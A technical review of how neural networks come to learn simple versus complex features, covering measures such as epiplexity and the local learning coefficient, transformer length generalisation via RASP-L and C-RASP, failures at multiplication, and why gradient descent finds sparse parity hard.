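The simple features are mostly colours and local patterns, while the complex ones have structure across many pixels. ResNet50 adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, so a simple feature can pass from an early block to the last layer almost unchanged. The network builds complex features gradually over many blocks.

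Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5 between K and the time at which a probe could first read the feature. This leaves about three quarters of the variation in timing unexplained. After the first pass through the training data, the features that contributed most to the network's decisions were no simpler than the others, but after 90 passes they were mostly simple. This seems to be partly because the mechanisms themselves changed. The most important 1% of features became readable at earlier and earlier layers as training continued, even though the average complexity of all features had risen and then levelled off. If so, the complexity of a feature's mechanism isn't fixed even within one network, because training can keep simplifying a mechanism that already works.

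A linear probe can miss information that a layer stores nonlinearly, so K may overestimate a feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this clearly happens early in training, and some of the apparent simplification may therefore come from layers storing the same features more linearly. The score also covers only features that the network has learned, so the 10,000 from ResNet50 exclude any it failed to learn, whether simple or complex.

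The extraction method may also favour easy features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained four-layer perceptrons on strings of 32 bits to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four other bits. The task required both features equally and the networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature, with no sign that the network had learned the hard one.

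Learning order explains part of this gap, which narrowed but didn't close when Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first. A network can also compute parity in several ways, each with its own intermediate results. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all variation related to the four bits, the gap disappeared. Methods that look for the largest patterns in the activations can therefore miss a hard feature that the network uses just as much as an easy one. Fel and colleagues chose their 10,000 features to reconstruct the activations as accurately as possible, which favors features that account for much of the variation in the activations.

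### Epiplexity

V-information limits the decoder, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole datasets. It uses the minimum description length principle to choose among programs that predict the data within a given time limit. The chosen program minimises the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. Its length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract. The correction bits measure the part of the data that looks random to that observer.

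The clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret number into a long string of random-looking bits. Its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the program and the secret number are short. Yet no fast method can predict the bits without the secret number. Finzi and colleagues proved that for observers restricted to reasonably fast programs, such a string has almost no epiplexity and looks almost entirely random, as it would to a network.

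Epiplexity also has a version for predicting labels from inputs, which makes it a candidate measure of mechanism complexity. Under the formal definition, PARITY is still simple, because a short, fast program computes it. But Finzi and colleagues can't search all programs, so they estimate epiplexity with neural networks. In the easier of their two methods, they train a network on fresh data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

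This estimate can differ greatly from the definition. Suppose a network guesses a yes-or-no label for 10,000 examples, with a loss of 1 bit each, then suddenly learns the rule and makes no more mistakes. The area is 10,000 bits, even if the rule needs only a few units, because it reflects the difficulty of finding the mechanism as well as its size. If the network never learns the rule, the curve stays flat and the area is zero, the same as for pure noise. This may be an advantage when studying what networks learn easily, as long as nobody reads the area as the size of a mechanism. Finzi and colleagues mention that the definition could be restricted to models that a given training procedure can reach, which would bring it closer to the estimate.

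### Volume in weight space

The third approach measures how much the weights can change before the network performs worse, rather than looking at individual features or units. If a mechanism uses only a few weights, the others can vary freely, but if it depends on many precise values, almost any change does damage.

The theory behind this is singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single trained network. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is higher by less than ε. For small ε,

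V(ε) ≈ c × ε<sup>λ</sup>,

where c is a constant (in some cases there is also a logarithmic factor). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the permitted loss falls, so the solution is simpler.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss is either w² or w⁴, with its minimum at 0.

| | Loss w² | Loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
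| Permitted range of w for ε = 0.0001 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Permitted range of w for ε = 0.00000001 | −0.0001 to 0.0001 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bits needed to pick out the first range between −1 and 1 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

When the permitted loss falls by a factor of 10,000, the range shrinks by a factor of 100 (10,000 to the power 1/2) for w² but only 10 (10,000 to the power 1/4) for w⁴. The last row shows that when λ is half as large, the weight's description length is also half as many bits. Adding a second weight that didn't affect the loss would leave λ unchanged. In classical statistical models, every parameter adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be far lower.

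A Bayesian learner would favour solutions with a low λ. Such a learner starts with some probability for every weight setting and updates it according to how well each setting explains the data. The total probability that ends up in a region depends on the region's free energy, which is roughly

n × L + λ × log n,

where n is the number of examples and L is the loss per example at the minimum. The region with the lowest free energy wins. For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples the free energies are about 5,192 and 5,461, so the simple solution wins. With 100,000 they are about 51,115 and 50,576, and the complex one wins. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples. A Bayesian learner therefore has a simplicity bias that more data can overcome, provided that the complex solution fits even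 slightly better.

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by taking random steps around the trained weights, with a pull back towards them, and measuring the average rise in loss. If the loss rises only a little, λ is low. They tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true λ is known from theory, and found it accurate.

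They then trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches of examples per step and higher momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all lowered λ and raised accuracy on new images. Most of these networks had a training loss near zero, so the loss alone couldn't distinguish them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, a 2025 paper, proposes a related measure. It is the volume of nearby weights that keep the network's outputs almost the same, so it can be used even when training hasn't reached a minimum.

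The link to description length implies that a network with a low λ should be easier to compress, which can be tested on larger models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout their training. They rounded the weights to a small set of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. For models with up to 6.9 billion weights, that number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ over much of training (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit leaves out some of the snapshots, but the agreement is still impressive because λ is estimated by taking random steps around the weights, which is quite different from rounding them.

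The absolute size of the λ estimates can't be checked for a large transformer, because nobody knows the true value. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings and probably differ from the true values. A more basic limitation is that λ describes all the weights at once, so it measures the complexity of a single feature's mechanism only if the network computes nothing else.

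A common objection to the Bayesian argument is that gradient descent follows one path from one random start instead of weighing every region of weight space, and it may never come near the region with the lowest free energy. The ResNet18 results partly support this objection, because the λ of the trained networks was affected by learning rate and momentum, which a Bayesian learner doesn't have.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer a partial answer. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, with low-loss regions as the pores. Under their assumptions, which include large batches and long training, the weights settle into a version of the Bayesian distribution modified to account for how easily training can reach different settings, which depends on λ. Their experiments with several networks are consistent with this model.

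If this is right, λ helps to predict where a network will settle within the region it has reached. But the result is local and applies to late training, so it can't be used to predict which region the network will reach. For small transformers trained on PARITY, the main difficulty is reaching a good region.

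## When do the two kinds of complexity disagree?

Some features are easy to describe briefly but hard for a network to build, and for others the reverse is true. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Cheap to build | Costly to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Short to express** | The top left pixel is dark | The product of two four-digit numbers |
| **Long to express** | A certain 3 × 3 pattern appears somewhere in a 28 × 28 image (for a convolutional network) | Labels chosen by coin toss for 1,000 photographs |

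Input and mechanism complexity agree on two of these. "The top left pixel is dark" is a single condition, and one unit with one nonzero weight can detect it. The list of coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and a network that reproduces it has to store about that many in its weights.

### A pattern anywhere in an image

Suppose each pixel is either black (1) or white (0), and the pattern is a small X of five black pixels and four white ones. The X can start at 26 positions across and 26 down, so it can appear in 676 places. Written in terms of individual pixels, the feature is an OR of 676 terms with nine conditions each, for a total of 6,084 conditions.

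A convolutional network needs nine weights for this. They are +1 where the X is black and −1 where it is white, so the weighted sum of a 3 × 3 patch is 5 if all nine pixels match and at most 4 otherwise. The network applies the same nine weights at all 676 places, takes the highest sum and checks whether it is above 4.5.

A fully connected layer built the same way needs a separate unit for each place, so it has 676 units and 6,084 weights. Each unit also connects to the other 775 pixels, and training has to keep those 523,900 extra weights close to zero.

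The *Simplicity-Bias Research Project* describes architecture as largely a translation between the two kinds of complexity. In this example, the same 6,084 conditions translate into nine weights in the convolutional network and 6,084 in the fully connected one. The fully connected network has the advantage if the X only counts in the top left corner. The feature then has nine conditions, and a single fully connected unit can detect it, while the convolutional network still checks every position for the X and needs another layer to ignore 675 of the results.

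### Multiplying four-digit numbers

A program for long multiplication takes a few lines. To find the fourth digit from the right of 8,331 × 5,015, it adds the four products in that column: 8 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 48. The carry from the previous column is 1, so the sum is 49 and the digit is 9. Because of the carries, this digit can depend on ten products and all eight input digits.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on this task, starting from random weights. The 80,800 training examples covered about one in a thousand of the possible pairs, so memorising answers wouldn't have been enough. The network wrote each answer from right to left. After 13 passes through the data it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole answers, and it was no better after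 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did equally badly. Accuracy on the training examples was also about 1%, so the network hadn't overfitted.

The same two-layer network learned the task when they changed the training in either of two ways:

- In the first, the training examples initially included all the steps of long multiplication. The researchers removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass, until only the question and the answer were left. The final network gave its answer directly and got 100% of new products right.
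- In the second, the examples never included the steps. Instead, an auxiliary loss trained parts of the second layer to predict the running sum for each column, such as the 49 above. This network reached 99%.

So even the small network has a good setting of the weights, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Bai and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in the network trained with the steps. In the first layer, each attention head attends to a pair of digits and stores information about their product at some position in the text. In the second layer, the heads retrieve the stored products needed for the next digit.

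The order of learning fits this explanation. With ordinary training, the network first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right. It never learned the four in the middle, which depend on many products. Bai and colleagues conclude that gradient descent got stuck in a local optimum that lacked the necessary long-range dependencies, or links between distant parts of the text.

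Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing the numbers in a row, not from multiplication itself. Wei wrote the numbers in binary and arranged the products of their digits in a grid, so that every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A convolutional network with 321 weights, applied repeatedly to the grid, learned the rule from numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, making no mistakes on the 50 random pairs tested at that length. Transformers given the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids.

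This is good evidence that how hard the task is to learn depends on the encoding and the architecture. However, the grid already contains all the products of digits, and the training data gave the correct result of every step. Wei's network and both of Bai's successful ones had help with the intermediate results, so the main difficulty may be discovering these results from the final answers alone.

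Language models that reason in steps write down the intermediate results themselves. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models on multiplication, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 scored 14.2% with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 20.6% to 42.2%, so reasoning was not always enough in 2025. Today's leading models are stronger and can run code, so four-digit multiplication is no longer a problem for them in practice. Small models still make many mistakes. In *Close enough?* (2026), one got only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers right.

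Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use such steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication data in which a minority of the examples showed the working. When that share was 10% or 25%, accuracy was close to zero after ordinary training, but reinforcement learning raised it to 100% as the answers became longer.

Larger models may also use a different mechanism from smaller ones. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that small Qwen2.5 models did clearly better on products that appear in a text corpus, which suggests memorisation. The larger models more often made errors typical of long multiplication, such as answers off by exactly 10 or 20. If this interpretation is right, the small models learn multiplication as an arbitrary list, while the larger ones have begun to learn the short rule.

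### Short programs that no network can run

The gap between a program's length and the computation it requires has no upper limit. The standard example uses Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape while switching between a fixed number of states. Some eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number for n states is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes before stopping, starting from a blank tape. It is 47,176,870 for five states, and for six states it has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

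Yet 60 bits are enough to describe any six-state machine. Given unlimited time and memory, a short program could therefore compute the six-state number by running the right machine and counting its steps. A program that adds this number to its input would be only slightly longer. But no feasible network could compute the same function, because it wouldn't have enough output units to represent the answer.

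This works only if the function depends on the entire number. "Is the six-state Busy Beaver number even?" has the same answer for every input, so a tiny network can be correct by always giving that answer, although nobody knows which answer it is.

No training set could contain Busy Beaver sums, so the example has little direct practical importance. The gap is limited in the other direction, because any feature with a small mechanism has a fairly short program. That program is the network, made up of its weights and the code that runs them. If Wei's 321 weights have 16 bits each, they take up 5,136 bits, and the code adds a fixed amount.

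So if program length were the only measure of input complexity, the "long to express, cheap to build" cell of the table would be empty. The X in the image is long as a formula over pixels, but as a program it is a short loop. Multiplication also has a short program, but it would be enormous as an OR of ANDs. Part of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from using different measures of input complexity.

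### Writing programs for a transformer

Ordinary programs can loop any number of times, which a transformer can't do in one pass. The two kinds of complexity might agree better if program length were measured in a language limited to what a transformer does easily.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a language, RASP-L, a restricted version of an earlier language for describing what transformers compute, RASP. Each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one transformer layer. A line can apply an operation to every position separately, or combine values from earlier positions that meet a condition, as attention does. Programs have no loops or branches. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the text.

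They conjecture that a network trained on short inputs will also get longer ones right (length generalisation) when two conditions hold. A short RASP-L program must solve the task at every length, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs. They also suggest, as a simplified model, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

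Zhou and colleagues found short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers trained from scratch on these tasks could also solve them on longer inputs than they were trained on. For example, transformers trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100. Zhou and colleagues found no short program for addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, and transformers trained on these tasks failed on longer inputs.

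The two copying tasks show why small differences matter. To copy "c a d b", a network can search the original for the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows it. This doesn't work for "a b a a b", because "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by "a", so the network has to keep track of its exact position instead.

The conjecture also correctly predicted the effect of changing a task. Writing the digits of a sum from right to left makes the carries easier and gives a shorter RASP-L program. With markers to help match up the digits, most networks trained this way on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible carries. Networks that wrote the sum from left to right failed this test and learned more slowly. Intermediate steps didn't always help. When Zhou and colleagues added steps with no short RASP-L program to the task of finding the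 most frequent symbol, the networks did worse.

Zhou and colleagues also compared RASP-L with Fourier degree. The task was to say whether all 20 bits of a string were ones, but in training the last five bits were always ones. A learner that prefers the lowest degree would ignore those five bits, since they never vary. The transformer instead answered correctly every time when tested on strings whose only zeros were among them. In RASP-L, "search for a zero anywhere" takes one line, and excluding five positions would make the program longer. They note that this result is specific to transformers and doesn't hold for multilayer perceptrons.

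One weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. A second objection, from *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), is that training may not easily find a short program even when one exists, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically.

### Programs that count

C-RASP, a related language, is precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. No C-RASP program computes PARITY, but a three-line program computes MAJORITY by counting the ones, counting the zeros, and checking whether the first count is larger.

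*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs once its training inputs are long enough. The learner is given the correct output for every input up to half the maximum length. Among the transformers that fit all these outputs, it selects one that is almost as simple as possible according to a fixed penalty. Real training uses only a sample of inputs and follows gradients, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

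They also proved that the transformers covered by the theorem cannot perform some tasks. When these transformers process the second half of an input, they can only use a small summary of the first half, whose size grows with the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough to store a count, since any count up to 1,000 fits in 10 bits, but copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000 of them. Adding long numbers is impossible for a similar reason.

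The theory predicted the results of training well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs on all 13 languages that have programs, but not on the other four.

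In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found a procedure that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 125 languages. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to 500 symbols on languages with a C-RASP program, but fell rapidly beyond the training length on the others.

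The procedure can separate languages that look almost identical. One consists of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and the other of the blocks "ab" and "aabb". Only the first has a program:

- In the first language, the strings "b" and "bba" both have one more b than a, but they need different continuations. Counting distinguishes them. In "b", the surplus of b's has been one at one position and has never been two. In "bba", it has been one at two positions and two at one position. Any "ab" blocks before them make no difference, because they never create a surplus of b's.
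- In the second language, "a" and "aab" both have one more a than b. An "a" may follow the first but not the second. Earlier "ab" blocks also create a surplus of one a, which spoils the same method of counting, and no other C-RASP program solves the problem.

These experiments tested whether training can ever succeed. For each language, Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the network settings that worked best on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random starts and plotted the best successful run. The failures are therefore convincing, but the successes don't show how often ordinary training would work. An earlier study by Li and Cotterell found that transformers generalise on a much smaller class of languages. It tested only three languages from the disputed group, and it trained the networks to accept or reject whole strings instead of predicting the next symbol, so the type of training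 may matter too.

### Where C-RASP fails

C-RASP is a less reliable guide to what is hard for language models already trained on large amounts of text. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested four such models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on strings of up to 50 symbols. The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, even though this task has no C-RASP program. Reporting the symbol after the first occurrence of a given symbol does have a C-RASP program, but the models did poorly at it. They were also better at reporting the symbol to the right of a given one than the symbol to its left, although the two tasks should be equally hard according to the theory.

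Some of the predicted limits reappeared on longer text. When the models copied about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin, errors mostly began at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different places. Extra training on the left and right versions of a task removed the gap between them when the task had a C-RASP program. The theory therefore seems to describe what training can achieve at long lengths better than what a pretrained model can already do at short lengths, where it can reuse mechanisms built during pretraining.

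C-RASP is about extending a task to longer inputs, so it doesn't explain why a task is hard at a fixed length. The numbers in Bai's experiments always had four digits, so the failure to learn multiplication, even on the training examples, needs a different explanation. The slower training on left-to-right addition suggests that program length affects how easy a task is to learn at a fixed length, but this is much weaker evidence than the results on longer inputs.

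Even when a short program exists, identifying it may require extremely long training inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proved that no computable formula gives a sufficient input length for all C-RASP programs of a given size, even those that need only two layers. For example, one program might accept only strings that encode a whole-number solution to some equation, while another rejects every string. The two differ only on strings that encode a solution. The shortest of these may be extremely long, and no general method can determine whether one exists. The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function, as the Busy Beaver numbers do.

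The result is less extreme for transformers that do all their calculations with fixed precision, which can express fewer functions. The sufficient length is then exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case the learner needs at least one string of exponential length. These bounds assume a perfect learner that sees every string up to that length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) calls finding such bounds for gradient-based training a major task for future work.

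RASP-L and C-RASP bring program length closer to mechanism complexity by building facts about the transformer into the language, so the measure changes with the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) used a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer problems. Copying, parity and addition can each be written as a short RASP-L step repeated many times, and the looped networks generalized to longer inputs better than the baselines.

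## Why is parity hard for gradient descent when it is so short to state?

Parity is hard mainly because gradient descent gets very little information about which positions matter. Small networks can fail at it even when all strings have the same length, so the difficulty isn't only in extending a rule to longer inputs. Sparse parity shows this lack of information most clearly, because the learner has to find k unknown positions among n bits. If each bit is +1 or −1, as in the Fourier expansion, the label is the product of the k relevant bits. The inputs are uniform, so every string is equally likely.

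### A nearly correct guess is no better than chance

Suppose the label is x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> and a learner guesses x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>4</sub>. The guess is correct whenever x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>4</sub> are equal, which is true of exactly half of all strings. So a guess with two of the three positions right is no more accurate than one with none right.

Any two different parities are also uncorrelated. When we multiply them, the bits they share cancel out, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. This leaves the parity of the bits that only one of them uses, which is +1 for half of the strings and −1 for the other half, so the product averages to zero.

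For most features, finding part of the feature already improves a learner's predictions. For example, if the label is the majority of three unknown bits, each of those bits matches the label 75% of the time, so a learner can find them one by one.

### How much the gradient reveals

Gradient descent adjusts many weights slightly instead of guessing whole sets of positions, but it has the same problem. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) measured how much the gradient would differ if the target were another function from the same collection. A gradient that barely changes from one target to another can't guide the network towards the right one.

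Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target and ½(p(x) − h(x))² the loss, averaged over all inputs. Let g<sub>j</sub>(x) be the rate at which the output changes when weight j increases. The proof has five steps:

1. The gradient for weight j is the average of (p(x) − h(x)) × g<sub>j</sub>(x).
2. This is the average of p(x)g<sub>j</sub>(x) minus the average of h(x)g<sub>j</sub>(x). The first average is the same for every target, so only the second, the correlation between h and g<sub>j</sub>, carries information about the target.
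3. The possible targets are uncorrelated with one another, like perpendicular axes. The squares of their correlations with g<sub>j</sub> therefore add up to at most the average of g<sub>j</sub>(x)².
4. With M possible targets, the mean of these squares is at most the average of g<sub>j</sub>(x)² divided by M.
5. Adding up all the weights gives

variance of the gradient over the possible targets ≤ G² / M,

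where G² is the sum, over all weights, of the average of g<sub>j</sub>(x)².

The architecture affects only G, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't remove the division by M. With 50 bits and three relevant positions, M is 19,600, and the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G/140. With 25 relevant positions, M is about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> and the limit falls to G/11,000,000, which is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that networks often use.

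In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, which adds a random error of roughly G/√B. B must be about M for this error to be as small as the signal, which means about 20,000 examples for a parity over three positions and 130 trillion for a parity over 25.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities in which each position had a 50% chance of being relevant. The networks had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, which is more than enough to express any parity. The networks did worse as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits they did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

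A weak signal isn't enough to prove that training must fail, so the formal argument also assumes that each gradient has a tiny error, which may be the least helpful error possible. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the argument to gradients computed from a finite dataset. On m random examples of n bits, different parities are no longer exactly uncorrelated, but the correlations between them are very likely to all be below √(4n/m). With 50 bits and two million examples, this limit is 0.01.

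### Statistical queries

The argument comes from the statistical query model, which Kearns (1998) introduced in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*. In this model, the learner chooses a yes-or-no question about a labelled example, such as "Are the first bit and the label equal?", and receives the probability that the answer is yes for a random example, with an error of up to a chosen tolerance. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent fits this model fairly well, because a gradient is also an average over examples, which a batch only approximates.

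Kearns proved that when the target is a random parity of n bits, the true probability for any such question has a variance of at most 1/2<sup>n+2</sup>. For 50 bits, the probability typically changes by no more than 0.000000015 from one target to another. If the tolerance is 0.001, the same reply is acceptable for nearly every parity, so the learner learns almost nothing from it.

The number of questions needed follows from step 3 of the proof above. A question can have a correlation larger than the tolerance τ with at most 1/τ² parities, since otherwise the squared correlations would add up to more than 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, an unhelpful reply therefore rules out at most 10,000 candidates, so finding 25 positions out of 50 could take about 13 billion questions. For three positions out of 50, the same calculation gives only two questions, so the bound excludes very little, and small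 networks do learn such parities.

### Solving parity with equations

A method from school algebra, Gaussian elimination, finds any parity from a small number of examples. Suppose that the bits are 0 and 1 again, and that the label is 1 if the number of ones in the relevant positions is odd. For three-bit strings, let s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub> be 1 for relevant positions and 0 for the others. Each example is then an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0:

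| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub> = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub> = 0 |

Adding the first equation to the third gives s<sub>3</sub> = 1. The second then gives s<sub>2</sub> = 0, and the first gives s<sub>1</sub> = 1, so the relevant positions are the first and the third.

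For 50 bits, about 52 random examples are enough on average, and the calculation takes a fraction of a second even with 25 relevant positions. If the learner knows that only three positions are relevant, it needs fewer examples. Each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets of three, so after 25 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is below 0.1%.

The examples therefore contain all the necessary information, and a fast method can extract it. The difficulty depends on the learning method as well as the function. Gaussian elimination uses the exact label of each example, whereas averaging over many examples mixes the labels together.

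Stochastic gradient descent with very small batches does have access to individual labels. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) used this access to show that the method can learn any parity in a reasonable number of steps if the network's starting weights are carefully constructed. In effect, the weights can be chosen so that training runs an algorithm like Gaussian elimination. No ordinary network starts this way, so results showing that gradient descent fails must also make assumptions about the starting weights.

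### What noise changes

Elimination breaks down if some labels are wrong, because it adds many labels together and the errors accumulate. As Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, if each label is wrong with probability η, a sum of s labels is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)<sup>s</sup>.

When 10% of labels are wrong, the sum of 10 labels modulo 2 is right 55% of the time, and the sum of 25 is right only 50.2% of the time.

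At 50 bits, one can get around this by trying new sets of examples, since about one in 194 sets of 50 has no wrong labels, and further examples will show which solution is correct. At 1,000 bits, the chance of an error-free set is about 2 × 10<sup>−46</sup>. Blum and colleagues found a better method, which is to collect far more examples than necessary and add pairs that agree on a block of bits. Each addition cancels the whole block, so each final sum contains few labels. The number of steps still grows roughly as 2<sup>n/log n</sup>, only slightly better than trying all 2<sup>n</sup> parities.

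Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can learn sparse parities from noisy labels much faster than by trying every possible set of input bits, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this being true. If it is, noisy parity is hard for every learner, not just gradient descent.

Label noise does little harm to gradient descent. If 10% of labels are wrong, every correlation with the label falls to 80% of its previous size. Gradient descent averages over many examples, so individual errors matter little, but this averaging also makes parity hard to detect.

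### Hidden progress

Ordinary networks can learn sparse parities when k is small. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two to four relevant positions, using new examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a constant times k, which is close to the lower limit from the statistical query model. The exponent increased for longer strings, so this scaling doesn't hold indefinitely.

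Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of the run and then rose suddenly. Despite the sudden rise, training did not behave like a random search, which would sometimes succeed early; none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues attribute this to a small but consistent push on the relevant weights. An example is a single rectified linear unit (ReLU) with five inputs and all weights starting at 1. It outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The label is x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, and the loss is minus the output times the label, so training increases the correlation between them.

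The unit is active exactly when MAJORITY is 1. The gradient for the first weight depends on the average of x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> × x<sub>1</sub>, which is just x<sub>2</sub>, over the strings that activate the unit, so it is proportional to MAJORITY's Fourier coefficient on a single bit, 3/8. The gradient for the third weight depends on x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> in the same way, and MAJORITY's coefficient on three bits is −1/8. Gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights three times as fast as it lowers the other three. The unit can't compute x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> by itself, but its gradient distinguishes the two relevant bits from the rest.

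The gradient is much weaker on longer strings. With 51 bits and four relevant positions, it is only about 0.0011 for a relevant weight, though still 16 times as large as for an irrelevant one. Roughly 400,000 examples are needed to bring the random error for one weight down to the same size as this gradient. A large enough batch would reveal the relevant positions in one step, while small batches build up the same effect over many steps.

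Accuracy doesn't show this progress because parity needs all the relevant bits at once. Barak and colleagues designed a simplified network in which the effect can be calculated. It splits the bits into k groups with one relevant bit each, computes a weighted sum for every group and multiplies the sums together. On average, the gradient changes only the relevant weights, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With four groups, relevant weights that all start at 1 grow at the rate w³, so they grow slowly at first and then explosively. With 101 bits per group, the equations give approximately these values:

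| Share of training time | Size of each relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 50.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 99.7% |

The relevant weights more than tripled during the first 90% of the training time, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. In ordinary networks, too, the weights moved steadily away from their starting values while the loss and accuracy stayed flat.

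The proof for ordinary networks requires an even k, starting weights of exactly +1 or −1, and batches of about n<sup>k</sup> examples, but the experiments also succeeded with other starting weights and even with batches of one example. In 2024, Kou and colleagues proved that two-layer networks trained using only the signs of the gradients can learn sparse parities with about as many examples as the statistical query bound requires, as Paren notes.

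### When there is only one parity to learn

The variance argument doesn't explain why networks struggle with PARITY on all n bits. There is only one way to choose all n positions, so M is 1 and the bound is trivial. A learner could have the function built in. Any explanation must therefore be specific to a type of network and training method.

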